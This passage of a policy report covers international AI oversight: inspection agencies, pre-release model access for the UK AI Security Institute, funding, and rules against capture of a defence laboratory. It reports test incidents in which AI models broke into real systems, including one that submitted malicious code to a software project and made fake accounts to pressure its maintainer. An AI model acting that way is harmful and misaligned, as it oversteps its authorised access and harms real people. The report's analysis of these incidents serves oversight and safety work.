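The second premise, that time is short, also counts against a treaty. Ho and colleagues note that international standards usually take a long time to write, and that talks on verifying arms agreements often fail, as they did for biological weapons. If a catastrophe were a year away, national governments and companies would have to do nearly all the work, whether or not a central laboratory existed.

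The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency's inspectors a much larger job. Advocates cite nuclear weapons as an example of how treaties with clear limits normally come before institutions, but in this case the agency came first. Governments could likewise set up a small inspection agency for AI now and expand its powers as they agree on limits.

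### What inspectors could and could not do

An agency would probably begin with chips. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage writes that inspectors would need access to computing supply chains to know where the largest data centres were, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium. They could then visit the sites and count the chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might also let inspectors examine large training runs without learning a company's secrets.

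Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are being used for, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, design a medicine or answer customers' questions. Koonin argues that the difficulty of verification makes AI fundamentally different from earlier dual-use technologies. He adds that countries will follow the rules when it suits them, and that AI's benefits will make long-term restraint unpopular.

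Even good inspectors would miss something. Suppose ten groups tried to build forbidden systems in secret and inspectors had a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one escaped them would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Inspection would still have prevented nearly all the attempts, but people would need defences against the rest. Inspectors also cannot decide what happens after they find a violation. Brundage uses the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that an "IAEA for AI" would not be enough to prevent international crises. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, also urges governments to consider the model's limits before copying it.

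In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose going beyond inspection to halt dangerous advances, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Inspectors would have a clearer task, since any very large new training run would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the leading countries would have to give up much more.

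### The scientists' letter and two dissents

The October 2026 letter from about 400 scientists proposed something closer to inspection than to either kind of laboratory. According to Reuters, the scientists, from 34 countries, asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, eventually a public one. They also want developers to keep new advanced models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to adopt strict containment standards immediately, without waiting for governments. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) gives the number of signatories as 420 and says the body would also supervise how AI systems operate.

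These requests are modest compared with a global ban, and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face support them. A public register would help defenders everywhere learn how such incidents happened, including defenders at firms and agencies that no AI company would think to warn.

LeCun's view that the incidents were mostly engineering failures is a good reason to doubt predictions of human extinction, but a weaker reason to reject the letter, because containment standards and incident reports are normal remedies for such failures. He could still object that an international body would write worse standards than engineers who know the systems, or that it would slow down harmless work.

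Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that she thinks the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act gives European regulators power over companies that sell models in the EU. But Article 2 largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Act also can't bind a developer that stays out of the European market. An international register would cover some of that gap if the developer's own government joined.

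Governments are paying more attention to the risk of losing control over AI. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* reports that France raised it at the UN Security Council and asked for independent testing, oversight and legal liability. China's premier, Li Qiang, has also spoken of red lines that AI development must not cross. But agreeing on who may enter a Chinese or American data centre is much harder than agreeing that limits should exist.

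### Whether inspection and research compete

Inspection reduces the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI, and countermeasures raise the chance that defences against it hold. In Bengio's formula, halving the first chance helps as much as raising the second from 50% to 75%. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, either step alone reduces it to 10% and both together reduce it to 5%. The second step therefore removes 5 percentage points instead of 10, so a finance minister who has already paid for one has somewhat less reason to pay for the other.

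Whether research and inspection compete for money depends mostly on whether the research includes frontier models. The European laboratory would cost about €10.5 billion a year. An inspection agency ten times as expensive as the UK AI Security Institute would cost about £660 million a year, roughly 7% of the laboratory's cost. Cutting the agency would therefore save little towards the laboratory, and a small cut in the laboratory's computing budget could pay for the agency. A research programme on DNA screening or software repair would be cheap enough to fund alongside inspectors.

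Political attention is scarcer, because the same few ministers and diplomats would have to negotiate a treaty, a laboratory's budget and the rules for each. Announcing a laboratory is also more pleasant than restricting a national champion, so a government could use the laboratory as an excuse to avoid imposing restrictions. But much of the support for a European laboratory comes from people worried about economic decline. If the laboratory were rejected, its €30 billion would probably go to other industrial projects rather than to inspectors.

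Inspectors need researchers to work out which abilities are dangerous and how to detect a hidden training run, and researchers need the incident reports and access that inspectors can obtain. The British institute lost its early access to American models when the White House objected in September 2026, and access became possible again when the Trump administration lifted its block on 11 October. A treaty that guaranteed access would make such research easier to plan.

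Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accordingly treats them as parts of one system that combines national rules, an international agency that monitors those rules, a non-proliferation agreement and a joint development partnership led by the United States. Ho and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could help to bring about inspection, because countries might accept inspectors in return for access to the laboratory's AI. This would work only if the laboratory had something valuable to offer, and a country with strong companies of its own would have less reason to agree.

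Whether inspection must come first therefore depends on the research. Work on screening, patching and incident response can begin before any treaty, since it needs little permission and its results remain useful if negotiations fail. An international laboratory that trains frontier models would need to admit inspectors from the start, because other governments would want proof that it wasn't building a weapon.

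## Whether an outside body can get models, computing power, money and staff

Anyone can study DNA screening or rehearse an emergency shutdown, but working on the newest models requires the consent of the companies that own them. In September 2026 Britain found that it could also need the consent of the White House. The UK AI Security Institute was about as well placed as an outside body can be, because it belonged to a close American ally and leading companies gave it access to their models before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relied on those companies' goodwill.

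### How Britain lost and regained early access

The US government had been taking control of access to AI models since June. Two weeks after the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

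An executive order that month had promised a "voluntary process" in which developers would show models to the government 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House still called participation voluntary.

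The British institute kept its own access through the summer. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, for approved partners only. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic gave the model to American testing organisations but not to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. The institute still tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

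On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

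Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan quotes a blunter reason that a senior official gave Politico: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier.

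If a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, there is a good security reason to repair the most important systems before more people can use the model. But if American tests take up the whole period before release, British testers get the model on the same day as customers and can't warn anyone beforehand.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither company nor the president's representatives immediately replied when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, and that the restored access covered unreleased models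 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute seems to have got its access back in practice. In November, Anthropic published a system card (a document about a model's tests and risks) for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), includes a section on the institute's testing.

### Whether more members would mean more leverage

The White House interrupted the institute's arrangements with the companies through a request, without a new law. The request was enough because it came three months after an order that had taken Anthropic's best products off the market. Any outside laboratory that relies on voluntary access to American models runs the same risk, however good its relations with the companies.

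A laboratory run by several countries might be more exposed than Britain was, because its staff would come from many places and the June order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they worked. American officials would also worry about theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Officials could fairly ask why a new laboratory with a dozen sponsors would do better, since its security might be only as good as that of its weakest member.

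On the other hand, several governments can bargain together. Britain won its access back in 17 days with one minister lobbying. A group that included the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes machines that advanced chip factories need, would have more to bargain with. It could also offer electricity, sites for data centres and a large market. But its members would have to risk a trade dispute with the United States for the sake of a research laboratory, and some would probably prefer to negotiate exceptions for themselves.

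People who advise governments on AI disagree about how much leverage such a group would have. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, held under rules that keep speakers anonymous, one adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser thought Canada needed a coalition because it lacked the chips to be taken seriously alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that another participant had met employees of American AI companies who wanted mid-sized countries to "step up to the plate". Those employees don't control their companies' models, though, and couldn't have overruled the White House in September.

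The bargaining argument is strongest if the members negotiate access before they need it and if the United States signs the agreement. If it does not sign, a larger membership mostly adds people whom the US government might want to exclude.

### The nearest existing bodies

No organisation yet matches Bengio's proposal, but four existing efforts each have part of it.

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, is the closest in spirit to an independent body for researching AI defences. It started in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors and had raised more than US$35 million by August, including a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Its main project, Bengio's Scientist AI, is mostly safety research but could also help defenders.

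In February 2026 Canada's AI minister said the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. An unsigned news summary, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cites a source who put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million. If that is right, LawZero would have far more to spend but would depend heavily on Ottawa, which would provide at least two-thirds of the money it is known to have raised.

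**The network of government AI institutes** has the membership that LawZero lacks. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). NAAIMES (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members agreed to the new name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American and British institutes both belonged to the network, and Britain was coordinating it, when the White House made its request in September, but membership alone didn't protect British access.

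The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run joint tests that are useful but modest. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same three sets of questions, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the network, they recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, to see why laboratories testing the same model might get different results. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta publishes its weights, so the teams didn't need permission to test it.

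A second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Nine of the ten members took part in both exercises, but the United States did not join either.

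Each member of the network arranges its own access to unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Kenya also belongs to the network, but membership doesn't entitle it to use those agreements.

**The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has the widest political backing but the least capacity for research. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in 2025 to assess existing studies rather than run experiments. It presented its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, at a meeting attended by 170 countries. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, says that the scientists and the diplomats work separately and have no structured way to talk to one another. The panel could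 tell governments which defences are missing, but other organisations would have to build them.

**Apertus** shows what a small country can do without asking any company for a model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, along with the training code and details of the data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, as engineers call the individual weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb for the arithmetic involved gives

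6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about 60% of what Juijn and colleagues estimate for GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. The training took roughly 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed commercial price of $2.50 an hour, the bill would be about $15 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses, and a non-profit called Public AI serves it worldwide, using computing power from partners in several countries. No government can recall the model's weights. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan want a small coalition of mid-sized powers to share ownership of computing, data and models in a similar way, and they suggest biosecurity monitoring as one of the first pilots. Biosecurity monitoring would be a countermeasure, whereas Apertus is a general-purpose model.

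| | LawZero | Network of institutes | UN panel | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit in Canada | Voluntary network of government bodies | Expert panel under the General Assembly | Joint project of Swiss public institutions |
| Funders | Donors; Canada intends to join them | Each member pays for its own institute | The UN and its member states | Mainly the Swiss government |
| Budget | More than US$35 million raised by August 2025 | No common laboratory budget | No laboratory budget | About $15 million of computing for the larger model (estimate) |
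| Computing power | Far below frontier scale, judging by its funds | Whatever each member has | None for experiments | A share of Alps, a supercomputer with over 10,000 Nvidia chips |
| Access to frontier models | No announced pre-release access | Varies; Britain and the US test before release | None | None beyond its own, weaker model |
| Research on countermeasures | Partly, through oversight of AI agents | Mostly methods of testing | Reviews evidence only | Not a main aim |

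The British institute on its own comes closer to a working countermeasure laboratory than any of the four, because it has both specialists and early access to models. But Britain alone funds and directs it, so it is the kind of body Bengio wanted to improve on.

### What the money would buy

Large American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website. That is about $34 million an hour. All the money LawZero had raised by August that year would have covered roughly one hour of that investment, and the British institute's annual budget of £66 million would have covered less than three hours.

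The comparison exaggerates the handicap, because most of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers, which a defence laboratory doesn't need. A fairer comparison is with the cost of training one leading model, which the same article puts at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. Even with another $100 million, LawZero couldn't train such a model, but it could run thousands of smaller experiments on models that others had trained.

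Joint public funding has so far been small. When Canada joined a British project on alignment in 2025, it offered researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, along with computing time and private investment (Government of Canada, 2025). The project shows that two governments can fund research together without a treaty, but grants of this size would hardly pay for a team.

Pay is a harder problem than computing. Juijn and colleagues budgeted an average of €500,000 a year per employee for their European laboratory. At that rate, US$35 million would pay about 60 people for one year and leave nothing for computers. Paying 100 of the British institute's technical experts that much would take about two-thirds of its budget.

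Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute pays less than the private sector but still recruits very good people. Some researchers will evidently take a lower salary for work they believe in, particularly if the job gives them early access to important models. If the institute lost that access, it would therefore also lose one of its main attractions as an employer.

The OECD article gives an optimistic view of staffing, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people born in Paris or Toronto who now work in San Francisco. An international laboratory would have to persuade them to return home, often for much less pay.

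Company researchers also have better tools. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR estimates that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. An outside team can get some of the same help by renting released models. But it would need more people to do the same work without the best unreleased models, and it already has more trouble hiring than companies do.

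### Which defences need a frontier model

Whether an outside body can get the resources it needs depends heavily on what it tries to build. Several of the main countermeasures, including basic DNA screening and early warning of new pathogens, need no frontier model. Early warning mainly takes samples, sequencing machines and staff. Screeners do need specialised biological models to recognise dangerous sequences that an attacker has disguised with AI, but these are much smaller than the models that OpenAI or Anthropic sells.

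Procedures for shutting down a runaway AI system also depend mostly on people. Governments have to know who can switch off a data centre at any hour, and under what authority. Researchers can rehearse a shutdown on a closed network, using an open-weight model in place of the runaway system. They would miss tactics that only a stronger model could devise, but they would still find problems such as missing telephone numbers and slow court orders.

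To detect AI-run influence campaigns, researchers need realistic examples and account data. Open-weight models can write the examples, but social media companies hold the data. An agreement with those companies would therefore help more than early access to an unreleased language model.

An outside body can find many software flaws with an open-weight model some months behind the leaders, and repairing them protects people from attackers who use the same model. The British cyber agency has reported attackers using cheap open models, so this protection is useful. But such a model will miss flaws that only the best systems can find. A firm like Calif, which worked on PHP, can rent a released model, though the model's safeguards may stop it from writing the attack code that proves a flaw is real.

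For this reason, the institute's access is much more useful than an ordinary subscription. The institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Researchers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models themselves and study the models' internal workings, so a weaker model of this kind is sometimes more useful to them than a stronger one behind a company's filters.

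An outside body is most dependent on others for two tasks that clearly need frontier models. Researchers have to test a monitoring system on the most capable agents to find out whether it can catch them, because a weaker model may be unable to hide what it is doing. A defensive AI meant to outperform an attacker's also has to be among the best models in existence.

A simple calculation shows what early access is worth. Suppose open-weight models gain a dangerous ability L months after a company's best model does, and a defence takes D months to develop and install. A laboratory that can use the company's model begins L months before the ability spreads. One that has to wait for an open-weight version begins when everyone else does. Early access therefore shortens the unprotected period by

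D − max(0, D − L) = min(D, L) months.

If the lag is six months and a software repair takes two, early access removes the two-month gap with four months to spare, so a 17-day delay would do no harm. If a vaccine factory takes 18 months, early access reduces the gap from 18 months to 12, and a 17-day delay adds 17 days to it. Early access is most likely to close the gap entirely for quick defences, while work on slow ones needs to begin before anybody has the dangerous model. This calculation leaves out stolen models and models that escape from their developer, for which there may be no lag.

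### Ways to secure access

**Access required by law.** Parliament could give the British institute the right to test any frontier model sold in the country. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Companies could then no longer refuse out of commercial caution. But if the US government forbade a company to share its model, the company would face contradictory orders, and the easiest solution would be to stop selling the model in Britain. The law also wouldn't cover the powerful models that companies keep for internal use.

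An American law would be much stronger, since Congress has authority over the companies and the officials who might interfere. It could guarantee access for allied institutes that meet a security standard. A later Congress could repeal the guarantee, but that would take longer than informal pressure from the White House. Testers also often rely on a developer's engineers to explain how a model works, and no law can make those engineers eager to help.

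**Testing on the developer's premises.** If outsiders work inside the company, the model's weights stay there, which addresses the fear of theft. OpenAI has already admitted four outside groups as assessors. Working with outsiders can also lead a company to check more carefully and find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases of its models breaking into real systems during tests. The next month, while collecting records to share with METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

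Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. No outside team could read that many, so visiting researchers depend on the company's software and its choice of records. They would also have to develop their defences where the company could watch, which is awkward if the defences are meant to work against that company's models. Working on site doesn't remove the American veto either, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

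A laboratory's own secure site gives its researchers more independence, but it is expensive and easy to get wrong. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, which was the institute's normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody came to harm, and the institute has since improved its isolation and monitoring.

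The accident shows that a laboratory needs a secure building and a team to watch the experiments before it can safely begin. Five laboratories in five countries would each need both, and an American official deciding whether to lend them a model would look first at the one with the weakest safeguards. The accident doesn't show that outsiders are more careless than companies. Anthropic's four incidents also happened during tests with an internet connection, which an evaluation partner had left open by mistake.

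**Pooled public computing.** Governments that own enough chips can run open-weight models as they please, and perhaps train their own. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 specialised chips, and the EU's five planned gigafactories are each due to have more than 100,000 by 2027, according to the OECD article. Canada is offering up to C$890 million for public AI computing, Torys' *Canada launches AI SCIP* (2026) reports. A small share would go a long way. Five per cent of Jupiter for a year comes to

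1,200 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 million chip-hours,

which is more than the larger Apertus model took to train.

However, each public machine already has users and a national sponsor that expects them to benefit. Climate scientists and start-ups will object if a defence laboratory gets priority over them, and Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power to share out. Most of the chips are also American designs, so the US government could restrict future supplies, although it couldn't switch off machines already running. Public computing therefore gives a laboratory a dependable minimum of computing power, so it can keep working on open-weight models during a dispute while its governments negotiate over the newest ones.

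## Rules that keep one government or company from taking control

Whoever supplies a laboratory's money, chips or models can ask for something in return. Bengio therefore wants democracies to negotiate public funding together, but he did not work out rules to hold them to their agreement. Economists have studied capture for decades, mostly in agencies that regulate an industry, and their work helps explain why good intentions don't prevent it.

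### Why small groups often win

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry can profit from the government's power to tax and prohibit, especially by keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners as the import limit, but they would have had to share it with every firm that entered the business.

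Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory's warning would cost one AI company $1 billion in delayed sales and spare a billion people $10 of harm each. The world would gain ten times what the company lost. The company would still be willing to spend millions on lobbyists to delay the warning, while hardly anyone would write to a minister over $10.

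Stigler probably overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that within a decade or so the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and had passed environmental laws that industry opposed. They also note that some of his evidence may not reflect industry influence. He found that states set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed most with railways, but the states with looser limits may simply have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

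*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several conditions that make AI regulators easier to capture: fast innovation, resources concentrated in a few firms, and officials who know much less than the companies they oversee. Those officials ask for help from experts, who often work for the same companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies, whose income AI threatens, could also get a central regulator to serve their interests.

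Companies and governments have less to gain from controlling a defence laboratory than from controlling a regulator, because a laboratory can't license anyone or shut out a competitor. But they would still care which threats it studied, who heard first about a software flaw, and what it said about a particular model. They would care even more if it built a powerful defensive AI.

Stigler thought it useless to lecture officials about the public interest. He recommended changing who supports them politically and rewarding them "on a basis unrelated to their services" to the industry. Good rules for a laboratory similarly remove either the reward for pleasing a sponsor or the punishment for refusing one.

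### How much power the largest payer has

The obvious way to attract money is to give each member votes in proportion to what it pays. Suppose five countries pay 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10% of the budget, and a proposal passes with more than half the votes. The largest payer's power to decide the outcome is then considerably greater than its 40% share of the votes.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this. It counts every case in which one member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and a member's power is its share of all those cases. The other four countries can combine in 16 ways, including the one in which none of them votes yes. The largest payer's vote changes the result in 13 of the 16. It makes no difference only when the others have 0 or 10%, which is too little even with its help, or 60%, which is enough without it. The next three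 countries are each decisive in three cases and the smallest in one, so the largest payer's share is

13 / (13 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 13/23 ≈ 57%.

The country that pays 20% has no more power than the two that pay 15%. The table shows how other rules would change the result.

| Budget shares and voting rule | Largest payer | Second | Third and fourth, each | Smallest | Largest payer has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
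| 40, 20, 15, 15, 10; more than half | 57% | 13% | 13% | 4% | No |
| The same shares; two-thirds | 43% | 24% | 14% | 5% | Yes |
| The same shares, but half the votes divided equally; more than half | 24% | 24% | 17% | 17% | No |
| 25, 20, 20, 20, 15; more than half | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | No |

A two-thirds rule cuts the largest payer's power to 9/21, or about 43%. But it gives that country a veto, because the other four have only 60% of the votes. Its government could use the veto to stop the laboratory from studying a model built by the country's leading company, but not to turn the laboratory to weapons research. It therefore makes sense to require two-thirds of the votes to change the laboratory's mission but only a simple majority to start a study.

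Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that a country's votes should depend only partly on its investment. If the five countries divided half the votes equally and the other half by payment, the largest payer would have 30% of the votes and about 24% (7/29) of the power. Power would be shared much more evenly, and the largest payer would have to make only a small concession, though it might well object.

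Evening out the payments works even better. With shares of 25, 20, 20, 20 and 15%, any three countries have a majority and no two do, so all five have equal power. Under a two-thirds rule any four could pass a proposal, and nobody would have a veto. But somebody has to make up the difference. To keep the same budget, the two countries that paid 15% would have to pay a third more, and the smallest would have to pay half as much again. If they refused, and the founders capped each payment at 25% of the total, the other countries' 60 would have to make up three-quarters of the budget. The total would fall from 100 to

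60 / 0.75 = 80.

So the cap would cost the laboratory a fifth of its money.

The index is also limited because it treats every combination of countries as equally likely. In the first arrangement, if the smallest country always voted with the largest, the two would have 50% of the votes and could block any decision. Founders should therefore check which members depend on one another for defence or trade before relying on the index.

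### When the largest payer can leave

One vote per member would give each of the five countries 20% of the votes, however much it paid. But the largest payer could still threaten to leave if it lost a vote. If it contributed €40 million of a €100 million annual budget, the other four would have to pay two-thirds more or cut the work by 40%. They would probably give way, and the minutes would not show that they had voted under pressure.

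Multi-year pledges slow a government that threatens to withdraw its funding. Petropoulos and colleagues cite CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding before they can withdraw. But governments dislike binding their successors, and a later government may stop paying anyway. Paying several years' funding in advance into an account that the laboratory controls is safer, but harder for a finance minister to accept.

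A reserve gives the laboratory time to replace the money. In this example, €80 million would cover the missing €40 million a year for two years. If members also had to give two years' notice, the laboratory would have four years to find a new sponsor. But saving €80 million would take eight years at 10% of the budget a year, and during that time the laboratory would do less research on a threat that may be urgent.

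An endowment, which the laboratory invests and never spends down, could remove the threat permanently. If it can safely spend 4% of the fund each year, replacing the largest payer requires

€40 million / 0.04 = €1 billion,

or 25 years of that country's payments. The same calculation for the proposed European laboratory, at €10.5 billion a year, gives more than €260 billion for the whole budget. An endowment therefore suits a small laboratory that works on screening or software repair, but not one that trains frontier models.

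A laboratory that judges the safety of particular AI products should probably also avoid owning shares in AI companies, because it would lose money whenever it published bad news about them. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the non-profit, which studies trends in AI, holds chip and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio so that it will have more money in the scenarios in which its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a group that publishes statistics.

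Sponsors can also gain influence by paying only for projects they like. The usual remedy is a common fund that members can't earmark. Petropoulos and colleagues would put most of the money into core funding but also let companies pay for particular programmes, sometimes in return for part of the intellectual property. A defence laboratory that allowed this would need to set a low limit on such money and ban sponsors from owning the results. With these rules it would lose some donors, because many people give more readily to a project they have chosen.

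### The host country and the chips

The government of the country that hosts a laboratory can search it, refuse visas to its staff or forbid it to send results abroad. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 could lock most of an international team out of its own work.

The standard protection is a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host country promises not to enter the premises, seize records or prosecute staff for carrying out their official duties. For these laboratories, it should also cover visas and export licences. Each laboratory could keep copies of its essential work in two other member countries so that a host would gain less by breaking the agreement, although each copy would also increase the risk of theft.

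These treaties take time, which is partly why Petropoulos and colleagues chose a Joint Undertaking. They cite a supercomputing Joint Undertaking that began operating ten months after it was proposed. Immunity also takes away outsiders' right to sue. When a model that the British institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project, the maintainer could in principle have sued in a British court. A laboratory with immunity would need a claims tribunal, or a duty to waive its immunity when it harmed someone.

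Bengio wants his proposed laboratories to be non-governmental. A non-profit normally has to obey the law of the country where it operates. Governments can grant a non-profit privileges by agreement, as Switzerland has done for the International Committee of the Red Cross, but the laboratories' founders would have to negotiate these with each country.

Whoever owns the chips has similar power over the laboratory. A company that donates time on its cloud can withdraw it, and may be able to see when the laboratory runs large jobs. A government that pays for a data centre in its own country can give its own scientists priority. The laboratory should therefore own, or lease for several years, enough chips for its essential work, and use donated time only for projects it could do without. Owning chips is expensive, because AI chips last only about four years on average.

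Donated computing shouldn't earn votes either. A cloud company might value a million chip-hours at $2.50 each, although letting someone use idle chips costs it much less. If the gift counted as a $2.5 million payment, the company would get more influence than it had paid for.

### Appointments and borrowed staff

A government that can't win votes may still get its way if it chooses the director, who makes most decisions between board meetings. In the design by Petropoulos and colleagues, each country nominates one board member, whom the board must approve by supermajority. The board appoints and can replace the executive director. Companies may advise but not vote.

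The members of the laboratory's two expert panels would serve staggered terms. On a nine-member panel with six-year terms, for example, three seats would become vacant every two years. A government that gained control of appointments could fill three seats at first but would have to wait two more years for a majority, and by then it might have lost an election. The same delay would also slow reformers trying to replace a bad panel.

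Giving the director a single long term follows Stigler's advice about rewards, since a director who can't serve again has less reason to please anyone. Each of the five member countries could have one vote on appointments, with four votes needed to approve, so that the largest payer couldn't block a candidate alone. Any two countries could still do so, so the rules should specify who runs the laboratory during a deadlock.

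Seconded staff, whom a company or government lends and usually keeps paying, bring knowledge that the laboratory can't easily get by hiring. But a researcher who expects to return to a company may hesitate to embarrass it. The laboratory can reduce this problem by paying seconded staff itself, keeping them off any assessment of their employer's models, and limiting them to a small part of each team. Some companies would then lend fewer people, and those who came couldn't assess the models they knew best.

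### What company money does to research

Even a laboratory that took no company money would recruit from universities where such money is common. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined 267 computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received funding directly from a large technology company. Because the funding of the other 118 is unknown, the true share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Among professors with known funding who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58%.

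Companies pay for a much smaller share of individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, estimated that industry funded about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. But 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. They counted only funding acknowledged in the papers, so the 10% is a minimum.

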